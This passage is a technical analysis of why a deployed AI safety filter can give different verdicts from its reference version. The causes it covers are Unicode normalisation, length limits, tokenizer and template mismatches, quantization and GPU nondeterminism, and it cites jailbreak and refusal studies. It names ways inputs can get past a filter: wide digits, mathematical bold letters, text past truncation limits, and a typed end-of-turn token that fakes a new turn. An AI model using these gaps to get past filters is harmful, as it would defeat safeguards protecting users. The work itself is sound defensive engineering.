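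Unicode can represent "é" as one code point or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. According to the same notes, Rust's library does not treat such encodings as equal, so the normalisation step has to convert text to one of Unicode's four standard forms. NFC joins letters and accents where it can. NFKC also replaces many variant characters with ordinary ones, for example changing the wide digits in East Asian text to 0–9. If the prototype uses NFKC and the rewrite uses NFC, a card number in wide digits gets past the rewritten `[0-9]` rule.

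Two versions that use the same functions can still produce different results if they apply them in a different order. For example, some users write in mathematical bold capitals, such as 𝐁𝐎𝐌𝐁, which Unicode does not map to lower case. If the code applies NFKC and then converts to lower case, the result is "bomb". If it converts to lower case first, the bold capitals stay unchanged and NFKC turns them into "BOMB", which a lower-case word list does not match.

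### Length and truncation

Python measures the length of a string in code points, Rust and Go in bytes, and JavaScript in 16-bit units. An English letter is one unit in each of these measures, so English tests rarely reveal a mistake here. In an example from the Rust documentation, a match of three Greek letters ends at position 6, where Python would give 3. If Rust code finds a card number and Python code uses that position to cut it out, it will cut out the wrong characters whenever a Greek letter comes before the number.

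Limits on length are more dangerous. If the reference filter reads the first 3,000 characters of a message, a Rust version that counts bytes instead will read only about 1,000 characters of Bangla, because each takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding. The deployed filter would then never check a harmful request that falls between the 1,000th and 3,000th characters, though the reference version would. The users most affected write in languages where the filter may already be weaker, as Meta's figures for Llama Guard 3 suggest.

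The model has its own token limit, and the template uses part of it. One version might shorten the user's message before inserting it into the template, while the other fills in the template first and shortens the result. If the message is long, cutting the filled template from the end can remove the closing instruction that asks for "safe" or "unsafe", while cutting from the start removes the list of forbidden categories first.

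### Tokenizers, special tokens and templates

A tokenizer consists of a program and a vocabulary file, and two programs can split text differently with the same file. Many tokenizers, including Llama 3's, first cut the text into chunks with a regular expression, so any difference between regex engines can change the result. Llama 3's expression uses a look-ahead condition to keep the last of several spaces together with the next word. A port that dropped this condition would split text differently only where spaces repeat, so tests on ordinary prose would pass, but indented computer code would reach the model as different tokens. Updating the tokenizer library or vocabulary file can have similar effects, even without a rewrite.

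Special tokens, such as those that mark the start of the prompt and the end of a turn, create two further risks. Some tokenizers add the start token automatically, so the model receives it twice if the template also contains it. A user may also type the text of an end-of-turn token into a message. One version may treat this text as ordinary characters and the other as the real token, which would make everything after it look like a new turn. The user could then write instructions that seem to come from outside the message the filter should judge.

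Templates are easy to get slightly wrong, as the two wordings on Meta's page for Llama Guard 4 show. Wrong line breaks are harder to notice than wrong words. Many models come with a template in Jinja, a small language for filling text into forms, and a Jinja setting determines whether the line break after a Jinja instruction stays in the output. A developer who rebuilds the template by hand in Rust, or runs it with the other setting, can add or lose line breaks throughout the prompt.

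A template error affects every message that goes to the model, whereas a rule that misses Arabic-Indic digits affects only a few. If a missing line break lowered all log-odds by 0.3, the deployed filter would allow every message that the reference version blocks by a margin of less than 0.3. The size of the shift depends on the model, and a team can find it only by running both templates.

### Three rewrites from Python to Rust

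The following rewrites give some idea of how close a port gets in practice. None of them involves a learned guard model.

In *Rusting Volatility*, Gharaibeh and Baggili used language models to rewrite part of Volatility 3 in Rust. Investigators use Volatility 3 to examine a computer's memory after an attack. The rewrite took 68 hours of active work and produced 38 tools for Linux, totaling about 29,000 lines of code. Gharaibeh and Baggili ran the old and new tools on 11 memory samples, removed empty lines from the outputs, and compared them. Any remaining difference counted as a mismatch, including the order of rows.

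Of 417 runs, the Python version failed on 47 and the Rust version on none. In the remaining 370, the outputs were identical in 255 (68.9%) and different in 115. About 70% of these differences came from ordering or formatting, and about 10% were logic errors that needed fixing. A filter that returns only "allow" or "block" has no rows to order, so the better comparison is the logic errors, which occurred in roughly 12 of the 370 runs (3%). That figure is only a rough guide, because the runs reused the same 38 tools and the developers had already been correcting mismatches as they worked.

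Filter teams also face the problem raised by the 47 failures, because a reference version that crashes gives no verdict to compare with. Before counting disagreements, the team has to decide how to treat a crash, for example as a blocked message, and apply that rule to both versions.

IBM's ContextForge, a gateway between AI applications and the tools they use, has versions of its detector for leaked passwords and access keys in both languages. The detector is much closer to a safety filter, since it can block or redact text. A test file hosted by Glama (2026) runs both versions on the same data and compares the number of secrets found, the type and preview of each one, and the redacted text. It ignores the order of the findings, which avoids most of the harmless differences seen in the Volatility comparison.

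The file's stated aim is identical results for all inputs, but its 20 tests cover much less. All their inputs are ASCII (the basic English letters, digits and symbols), so they could not reveal any of the differences in handling scripts, accents or byte counts. Two of the tests never compare the results. One only measures the speed of both detectors on deeply nested data, and the other only checks that both run. The tests are also skipped if the Rust version is not installed, so a test run can finish without an error even if it compared nothing.

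Other pages from the project show why a team should check that its comparison ran. Glama's *Rust-Accelerated MCP Gateway Plugins* describes more than 1,000 cases in which two versions of a privacy filter must give byte-for-byte identical results. Glama's *Rust PII Filter*, a build report, lists that filter's comparison as "not run" because ten Python tests were still failing and the comparison would have shown mismatches. The two pages may date from different stages of the work. IBM's *rust plugins* says the gateway falls back to Python automatically when Rust is unavailable, so two installations with the same settings may run different detectors. An operator needs a log of which detector gave each verdict.

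GitGuardian, a company that scans source code for leaked secrets, moved its detection engine to Rust piece by piece. A dispatcher in the running system could send work to either version, and the company ran its other programs' tests after every change. It reports a threefold gain in speed but not how often the two versions disagreed. Its engineers also improved many detectors during the move, which saves work but makes accidental differences harder to spot among the intended ones. A filter team would do better to port each rule unchanged, confirm that both versions give the same verdicts, and then improve it.

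### Sharing components

GitGuardian called its Rust code from Python through the pyo3 library. A filter team can do the same with its text handling, so the prototype and the production service use one implementation. Doing this with an existing filter changes the reference version, so the team has to evaluate it again. For a new filter, sharing the code from the start takes less work.

| Stage | What both versions can share | What still needs a test |
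|---|---|---|
| Rules | One regex engine and one file of rules | Options such as ignoring case, and positions in bytes or characters |
| Normalisation | One function with one edition of the Unicode tables | The order of the steps |
| Tokens | One tokenizer library and vocabulary file, in fixed versions | Start marks, special tokens in user text, and truncation |
| Template | One template file and one program to fill it in | Which messages go into it |

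Two versions of a filter can share a file and still behave differently if they read it with different programs or settings. The same list of rules can match different text in Python and Go, and the same Jinja template can produce different line breaks under different settings.

A simple test covers most of the last column by saving the token numbers that each version sends to its model and checking that they are identical. If they are, the two models receive the same input, even if earlier steps differed. The rules need a separate comparison, because a rule can block a message before it becomes tokens. When something differs, saved copies of the normalised text and the filled-in template show where the versions first differed. The test messages should include several scripts, repeated spaces, final line breaks and texts longer than the limit.

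Two versions that share code also share its faults. If both used Python's regex engine, both would miss বোমা, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

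## Quantizing the model

Two versions of a filter can score identical token IDs differently because quantization has changed the model's weights. In the running example, the deployed version stores each weight in 8 bits. Filters for phones may use 4 bits, and most of the research is on 4-bit models.

### Rounding to 4 bits

A signed 4-bit number can take sixteen values, the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 divides its weights into groups that share a scale *s*. The conversion software takes the scale from the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs, and replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q*:

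$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{7.5}, \qquad q = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\,-8,\,7\big).$$

The clip function moves any result outside the range to the nearest endpoint, and the model then computes with *q* × *s*. If the largest weight is 0.75, the scale is 0.1. A weight of 0.34 is 3.4 times the scale, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.30. The largest weight becomes 0.70 because 7 is the highest number available.

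*QuantiBias* (2026) points out that rounding to the nearest value moves a weight by at most half the scale, so the largest error here is 0.05. With 8 bits, the same group would have a scale of about 0.006 and a largest error of about 0.003.

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 7.5, the scale would be 1 and 0.34 would become 0. Smaller groups limit this effect, as Khan and Tiwari (2026) found in *Sirius-Tiamat*. They tested Laya, a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and gives a probability for each of several possible answers, so it resembles a classifier-type filter. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits changed 76% of Laya's decisions when each weight matrix had a single scale, 9.6% when each row had its own, and 5.5% when each group of 32 weights had its own.

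Another method, NF4, spaces the sixteen values unevenly, with more of them near zero. GPTQ and AWQ use sample texts to choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. Two filters with "4-bit" in their names can therefore contain quite different weights.

### From rounding errors to changed verdicts

Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds the products. Suppose rounding changes three weights from 0.34, −0.18 and 0.07 to 0.30, −0.20 and 0.10. For inputs of 2, 1 and 3, the sum changes only from 0.71 to 0.70, because the errors nearly cancel. For inputs of 2, 1 and −3, it changes from 0.29 to 0.10. These errors pass through the remaining layers to the logits for "safe" and "unsafe". The same rounded weights can therefore change one message's score much more than another's.

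The verdict changes only if the resulting shift in log-odds crosses the margin. For any one message the shift is fixed once the weights are, but across many messages the shifts vary enough that a team can treat them as random. The simplest model adds an error ε to the margin *m*:

$$\tilde m = m + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

The error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the *noise scale*, whatever the margin. A message with a positive margin loses its block when ε is below −*m*. The probability of that is Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A message with a negative margin gains a block when ε is at least |*m*|, and because the distribution is symmetric, the formula is the same:

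$$P(\text{changed verdict}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

If σ is 0.4, the chance that a message gets a different verdict is 31% at a margin of 0.2, 16% at 0.4, and 0.1% at 1.2. The team estimates σ without labels by running both versions on a sample of messages and taking the standard deviation of the differences in log-odds.

The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of changed verdicts. If the messages near the threshold are spread evenly, with *d* of them per unit of log-odds, the sum is about 0.8σ*d*. For example, if 100 of 10,000 messages have margins between −0.1 and 0.1, *d* is 500. A noise scale of 0.1 would then change about 40 verdicts, and roughly 20 of those would be missed blocks. If the reference version blocks 500 messages, the missed-block rate would be about 4%.

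### A test on reward models

Shewale and colleagues tested this noise model in November 2026 on eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, six from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and two from the GRM family. They converted the models from BF16 to 4 bits with four methods, which gave 30 combinations of model and method. They then ran the models on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the model should score the better answer higher. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and a decision flips when conversion changes which answer scores higher.

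The quantized models flipped 1.1% to 12.3% of the decisions. The table gives the rates for the Skywork models, which are named after the language models they build on.

| Model | NF4 | FP4 | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 6.8% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 3.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
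| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The 0.03-point fall in accuracy mentioned earlier came from the 1-billion-weight Llama model under NF4, where 60 decisions changed for the worse and 59 for the better. The split is not usually this even. In the smallest model, round-to-nearest produced 258 new errors and 110 corrections. Among decisions with small margins, wrong ones flipped at a higher rate than right ones, but most had been right to begin with, so more right ones flipped in total.

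Larger models flipped fewer decisions because they made fewer close ones. Under NF4, 24.9% of the smallest Qwen3 model's decisions had margins below 2σ, compared with 7.0% for the largest. This matters for filters because developers often pick a small model to save time and then quantize it too. How accurately a method reproduced layer outputs did not reliably predict how many decisions it flipped. In the layers that the researchers checked in the 1-billion-weight Llama model, GPTQ's typical output error was a third of round-to-nearest's, but GPTQ flipped more decisions.

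The margins were a good indicator of which decisions would flip. In every combination, at least 89% of the flipped decisions had margins below 2σ. However, the formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 cases. For the 1-billion-weight model under NF4, it predicted flips in 7.3% of a held-out half of the pairs, but the actual rate was 3.8%.

The formula predicted too few flips in two of six cases with generative judges, which is an unsafe error for a filter, unlike predicting too many. These judges are general language models that choose between answers A and B, and their margin is the difference between the logits for "A" and "B". The largest underprediction was for Qwen2.5-3B with round-to-nearest, where the formula predicted a flip rate of 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%. Many of those flips had margins of three to five times σ, where the formula predicts almost none.

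Judges resemble guard models more than reward models do, because judges and Llama Guard both use the difference between the logits of two verdict tokens. The Qwen judge was weak, however, choosing the better answer in only 67% of pairs before quantization. A guard model trained for its task may have wider margins and behave better, but its developers would have to test that.

Reward models are also likely to look steadier than filters because a reward model compares two of its own scores, so an error that raises every score by 0.3 cancels out. A filter compares its score with a fixed threshold, so the same error would make it block every message that had scored less than 0.3 below the threshold.

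Shewale and colleagues compared the noise model with plain counting. When they estimated the flip rate from 200 RewardBench pairs, counting flips missed the true rate on the remaining pairs by an average of 0.99 points, and the noise model's formula missed it by 2.35. The formula did better on a set of maths problems with deliberately persuasive wrong solutions, where it was off by 0.59 points and the flip rate counted on RewardBench was off by 3.40. Counting changed verdicts is therefore the better choice when a team's sample resembles real traffic, and the formula, which uses the margins, is better when the team expects the traffic to change.

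The maths problems also give some idea of what an adversary could do. With round-to-nearest quantization, the smallest model ranked a wrong solution first on 10.5% of problems, up from 5.9%. NF4 made the GRM models harder to fool. When the researchers generated even more persuasive wrong solutions, the effect of quantization disappeared, because those solutions fooled the original models too. By analogy, quantizing a filter would matter most for harmful messages that the reference version only just blocks. A user who keeps rewording a request until it gets through will produce many of these.

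### Offsets, shrinkage and broken conversions

The noise model assumes that quantization pushes margins up as often as down. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found this nearly true for two language models that fill in several tokens at once. When a token's margin was below 0.1, quantization changed 47% of choices in one model and 51% in the other, close to a coin toss. With σ fitted to the data, the formula differed from the observed rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other.

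Shewale and colleagues found that round-to-nearest quantization mainly shrank the margins towards zero in some reward models, by about 41% in the smallest. Khan and Tiwari found that Laya's margins instead tended to shift in one direction.

Random noise and a constant offset change a filter's decisions differently. The same 10,000 messages include 500 per unit of log-odds near the threshold. Random noise with a σ of 0.1 makes the deployed filter allow about 20 messages that the reference blocks and block about 20 that the reference allows. If every score instead falls by 0.1, the deployed filter allows all 50 messages that the reference scores between 0 and 0.1 above the threshold, and it blocks no new ones. The team can correct a constant offset by moving the deployed threshold by the same amount, but that doesn't correct random noise.

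If quantization shrinks the log-odds towards zero, the effect depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 (log-odds of 0), no verdict changes. At a threshold of 0.2 (log-odds of −1.39), the reference version passes a message with log-odds of −1.5, but shrinking them by 10% gives −1.35, so the deployed version blocks it. Shrinkage therefore causes new blocks when the threshold is below 0.5 and missed blocks when it is above 0.5. Plotting the deployed version's log-odds against the reference version's shows whether the main problem is scatter, an offset or shrinkage.

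Some conversions are faulty. PyTorch's dynamic 8-bit mode, which also rounds the values passing between layers, changed 30% of Laya's decisions, although 8 bits should be enough. Nearly all the damage came from one kind of layer, and when Khan and Tiwari left that kind at full precision, the figure fell to 2.9%. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested four image classifiers after conversion to 8 bits for use on devices. The margin was a good guide to which inputs changed when the conversion kept the model's accuracy, but a poor one otherwise. A team that finds changed verdicts at large margins should suspect a fault in the conversion before ordinary rounding.

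A repair that works for one model may not work for another. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantized the intermediate results that a chat model keeps for earlier tokens, which are quantized separately from the weights. In Phi-3.5-mini at 3 bits, half of the tested responses flipped, and keeping five layers in 16 bits reduced this to 19.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, 7.8% flipped, and keeping the first six layers in 16 bits made no difference.

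Quantization can also leave a model unable to produce usable text. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that 99.8% of responses from the chat model Gemma-7B were invalid after it was quantized with SmoothQuant. If a guard model failed this way and its wrapper blocked content only when the output contained the word "unsafe", the filter would let nearly everything through.

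The choice of test messages also affects the result. With 4-bit weights in small groups, Laya changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training data and 21.4% on questions from public tests. Its accuracy on the public tests was close to chance even before quantization, which probably made many of its margins small. Khan and Tiwari reran the full-precision model with different batch sizes and found no changed decisions, so noise in the reference doesn't explain the gap. A filter for English chat that starts receiving computer code or Bangla may change more verdicts than its conversion test suggested.

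### Quantized guard models

There is little direct evidence on guard models. Meta tested Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 against Llama Guard 3-1B in several languages. F1 rose from 0.899 to 0.904 in English but fell from 0.939 to 0.873 in French. A company that tested only in English would conclude that the INT4 model was slightly better and miss the decline in French.

The French result doesn't isolate the effect of 4-bit rounding. Meta also pruned the small model (removed parts of the network) and distilled it (trained it to imitate a larger model), and any of these steps could have caused the drop. Meta doesn't report how many individual verdicts changed, so even the English figures don't show how closely the two models agree. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 is better thought of as a replacement with its own evaluation than as a copy covered by the original's evaluation.

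Red Hat AI's model card for a 4-bit copy of Llama Guard 4 compares the copy with the original on 39 datasets. The conversion used GPTQ with groups of 128 weights, left the final layer and the image-processing parts unchanged, and involved no pruning or distillation. The drop in average recall (the share of harmful items caught) looks very small, from 57.1% to 56.3%.

Recall fell on 28 of the 39 datasets, rose on 8 and stayed the same on 3. The largest drop was on a set of stereotyped statements, from 41.9% to 37.0%. The missed-block rate on that set must be at least 12%, because the copy lost at least 4.9 of every 41.9 blocks. The true rate could be higher, because new blocks on other harmful items would offset some of the losses.

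The number of drops in recall suggests an offset towards "safe". Random noise should sometimes raise recall on datasets where the original misses most of the harmful items, as long as many of the misses are narrow. But recall fell on 12 of the 18 datasets where the original caught fewer than half, and rose on only 4. Many of the differences are a point or two and some of the datasets are probably small, so this is weak evidence for an offset. A team with both models could settle the question by comparing their log-odds. If there is an offset, a slightly lower threshold would recover many of the lost blocks.

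No published study seems to count message by message how many verdicts change when a guard model is quantized. The nearest substitutes are the rates for reward models and for Laya.

### Refusals in quantized chat models

Far more research has been done on whether quantized chat models still refuse harmful requests, and the results from 2026 conflict. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of six models with different quantization formats. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while measures of text quality stayed steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from llama.cpp, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, as measured by the study's AI judge.

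Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that in seven of nine models, attacks succeeded no more often on the 4-bit AWQ version than on the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals fell by an average of 3.6 points in the small models it covers. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B complied with more unsafe requests at 4 bits.

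*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps explain why the studies disagree. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% after 4-bit rounding. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction on a different test. Kaya forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue, and an AI judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit version's.

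Kaya then tested whether any change to the weights of that size would have had the same effect. One set of test models had the real rounding errors in shuffled order, and another had random errors of equal size. On average, these models behaved almost like the originals. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling up the errors increased it. The direction of the change therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding, which differs between methods. An AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B showed no significant change in compliance, although the refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ version of a Llama 3.2 model of the same size had fallen by 23 points. The two studies also used different prompts, which may account for part of the gap.

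The size of the error is more predictable than its direction. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on ordinary web text. The methods tended to have their largest errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. If that holds for filters, messages that produced large errors in one conversion are worth keeping as tests for the next, even if it uses a different method.

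The 8-bit chat models, which are closer to the running example, showed smaller changes. Kaya found no significant change in compliance rate for any 8-bit version after correcting for the number of tests. But in the test with forced openings, the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, with changes in the two directions roughly cancelling out.

None of these figures can substitute for a filter's own disagreement rate. A chat model refuses over the course of a long reply, while Llama Guard's verdict depends only on its first token. A chat model may also recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Someone also has to decide whether each chat reply counts as a refusal, which adds errors that a filter's explicit "safe" or "unsafe" avoids. In Kaya's forced-opening test, the judge's labels gave an increase of 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B, while human labels gave 19.4 points with a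 wide margin of error.

The chat studies cast doubt on the common shortcut of approving a quantized model because it predicts ordinary text as well as the original. Kaya made a version of Llama-3.2-3B with only half of the real rounding error. Its predictions on harmless replies were almost unchanged, but its compliance rate on the jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

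## Arithmetic that varies with hardware and batch size

Two copies of a filter can have identical weights, receive identical tokens and still give different scores, because the order of additions affects the rounding. Three numbers are enough to show this in BF16. Between 256 and 512, the format can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 256 + 1 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the processor adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and then 258:

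$$(256+1)+1=256, \qquad 256+(1+1)=258.$$

Graphics processors (GPUs) usually add numbers at a higher precision than they store them. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) examined the machine instructions that run a language model on an NVIDIA A100 and found that most of the important routines add in FP32 and round to 16 bits only when they store the result. The order of addition still affects the result, because two FP32 sums of the same numbers might come to 256.9999 and 257.0001. Storing them in BF16 rounds them to 256 and 258, and the next layer starts from those values. In one 14-billion-weight model, the accumulated error grew exponentially from layer to layer.

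### The worst-case bound

Numerical analysts have a standard limit on how wrong such a sum can be. If a processor multiplies *n* pairs of numbers and adds the products in any order, then

$$|\text{computed}-\text{exact}| \le \frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i w_i|,$$

as long as *nu* is below 1. Here *u* is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 0.00000006 in FP32 and 0.004 in BF16. Two different orders can therefore differ by at most twice this limit.

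For 4,096 products in FP32, the fraction is about 0.00024. Suppose the products add up to 2 but their absolute values add up to 400. The limit on the error is then about 0.1, or 5% of the result, for one sum in one layer. When carried through dozens of layers, the limit soon exceeds any realistic margin. For sums done entirely in BF16, *nu* would be 16 and the formula would give no limit.

The bound is so loose because it assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. Real errors partly cancel. If they behave like random noise, their total grows with the square root of *n* (64 here) instead of with *n* (4,096). Measured differences are smaller still. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran general language models in FP32 on two types of GPU and found a median change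 of 0.000018 in the gap between the two highest logits. A message with a margin of 0.1 is almost certainly safe from a change that small, but the worst-case bound is too loose to prove it.

### What changes the order

A GPU runs a model as a series of *kernels*, small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The kernels that a language model normally uses fix the order of their arithmetic in advance, but they choose that order according to the size of the job. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a common explanation for varying results, that thousands of cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for running language models. In it, Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

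Suppose each output of a layer is a sum of 4,096 products. When the server processes many messages together, there are enough outputs to keep every core busy, so each core can add all 4,096 products for its own outputs. With only a few messages, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among four cores, which add 1,024 products each, and then combine the four partial sums. The products are the same, but the rounding happens at different points. The kernel may also switch to hardware instructions for smaller blocks of numbers, which can add them in a different order. The attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, often divides long texts among cores in a similar way.

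The number of messages in a batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so a borderline message could pass at midnight and exceed the threshold at noon. The server is still deterministic in the ordinary sense, since the same complete batch would give the same results. *Batch invariance* is the stronger property that each message gets the same result whatever else is in its batch. A filter's users need it because they control only their own message.

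Software libraries choose different kernels for different types of GPU, and many do so by running several and picking the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three types of NVIDIA GPU (A100, L40S and H100), it chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9, because some settings were almost equally fast. Two identical machines can therefore add numbers in different orders. The units that multiply matrices also round in undocumented ways that vary between hardware generations. Even software set to use FP32 may run in TF32, which keeps only 10 mantissa bits of each input.

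If a model is too large or slow for one GPU, engineers often split its matrices across several. With two GPUs, each adds half the products, and the system then combines the two partial sums. With four, it combines four. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method of combining them matters too. When the GPUs pass partial sums around a ring, the order of addition depends on a message's position in the batch. Some other methods avoid this.

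A test can easily miss these effects. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that some input sizes are batch-invariant, so a tester who used only 512-token sequences might measure no variation. Test messages should have the same range of lengths as real traffic, and batches should vary as they do in production.

### Twelve configurations

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect on four general language models, using all twelve combinations of GPU type (A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The models always chose the most probable token. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve combinations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

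| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 over twelve results means that the best and worst were at least 17 points apart. The spread is this large partly because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The text varied far more than the accuracy. In BF16, over 90% of the answers to those 500 problems differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

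The answers diverged where two tokens were almost tied. In one case, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and another configuration reversed the order. The DeepSeek models had many such near-ties, and because they write out long reasoning, they generated many more tokens where one could occur.

Some apparent hardware effects have simpler causes. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, runs on either side of midnight received different prompts because Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date. This alone made up to 37.6% of outputs differ between GPUs in tests that spanned two days. Comparing the prompts' saved token IDs would reveal the cause immediately.

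### Filters that read one score

Llama Guard's score comes from a single forward pass through the network. The closest evidence on how steady such filters are comes from *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026), which trained 180 small classifiers for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. In FP32, changing the batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001.

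In BF16, some labels changed, mostly near ties. When the gap between the two leading classes was below 0.01, 30.6% of labels changed, compared with 0.18% when the gap was at least 0.25. One probability moved by 56.7 percentage points while the label stayed the same, so unchanged labels are weak evidence that scores are steady. A filter that blocks at a fixed score might well have changed its decision on that input.

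Other single-pass systems also show small effects. Khan and Tiwari tested the decision model Laya in FP32 and found that its probabilities changed by at most 0.0001 across batch sizes. They cite a study of two other decision models in which changes of engine, restarts and batch differences altered up to 0.92% of decisions. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal values as input. For probes applied to the prompt, at most one verdict in 1,300 changed. But the batches were small, and according to the paper, safety probes are likely to be more sensitive because their margins are narrower.

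In Cooper and colleagues' test, changing the GPU type shifted the logit gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16 and 0.000018 in FP32. Suppose a guard model's log-odds moved by the BF16 amount on every message, up or down at random. In the running example, with 500 messages per unit of log-odds near the threshold, about 32 of 10,000 verdicts would change. With the FP32 amount, about one verdict in a million would change. These shifts come from general language models, so a filter team should measure its own. Still, a BF16 reference version moved to another type of GPU could plausibly fail a tolerance of 0.1%, even without rewriting or quantization.

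Setting a filter's threshold near 0 or 1 does not protect its decisions from numerical variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities across batches on NVIDIA and Huawei hardware. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. But a given shift in log-odds changes a probability less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5, and even that small change can carry a score across a threshold set there.

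Quantization can make a message's label depend more directly on other users' messages. Some 8-bit software rounds the values passing between layers as well as the weights, and sets the scale for those values from the largest one in the whole batch. A message that produces an unusually large value makes the rounding coarser for every other message in the batch. In the most sensitive classifiers Kasa and colleagues tested, changing the other texts in a batch of 256 altered about 3.7% of labels. Fixing the scale in advance removed the effect. Converting only the weights to 8 bits doesn't cause this problem, so the team in the running example needs to know which kind of quantization its engine uses.

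Batching can also change the model's input. Software often pads shorter messages so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. In classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, padding on the left moved each real token to a new numbered position, and changing the padded length altered 20% of labels. Some of these had wide margins, because the model effectively received a different input. Qwen3, which encodes only the distance between tokens, was unaffected. Llama models also encode position that way, so the risk is mainly in older classifiers.

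### Image hashes

Filters that look for known abuse images can have a similar problem. An ordinary hash changes completely when somebody resizes a picture, so these filters use perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar pictures. Each bit of a perceptual hash records whether a computed number is above or below a threshold. If the number is close to the threshold, a rounding difference can flip the bit.

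Apple's NeuralHash used a neural network to compute image hashes. Apple announced it in 2021 as part of a plan, later abandoned, to find abuse images in users' photo collections. Asuhariet Ygvar, a developer who extracted the network from Apple's software, warned that different devices could produce hashes for the same image that differed by a few bits. Apple's design looked for exact matches, so one changed bit could make it miss a known image.

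Meta's PDQ produces a 256-bit hash, and Meta suggests treating two pictures as a match if their hashes differ by no more than 31 bits. The allowance is mainly for resized or recompressed copies, but it also covers small differences between implementations. A copy that is 31 bits from the original in one implementation and 32 in another will still match only in the first.

### Filters that reason before the verdict

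When a filter writes out its reasoning first, one changed token can alter everything after it, including the verdict. Horace He asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

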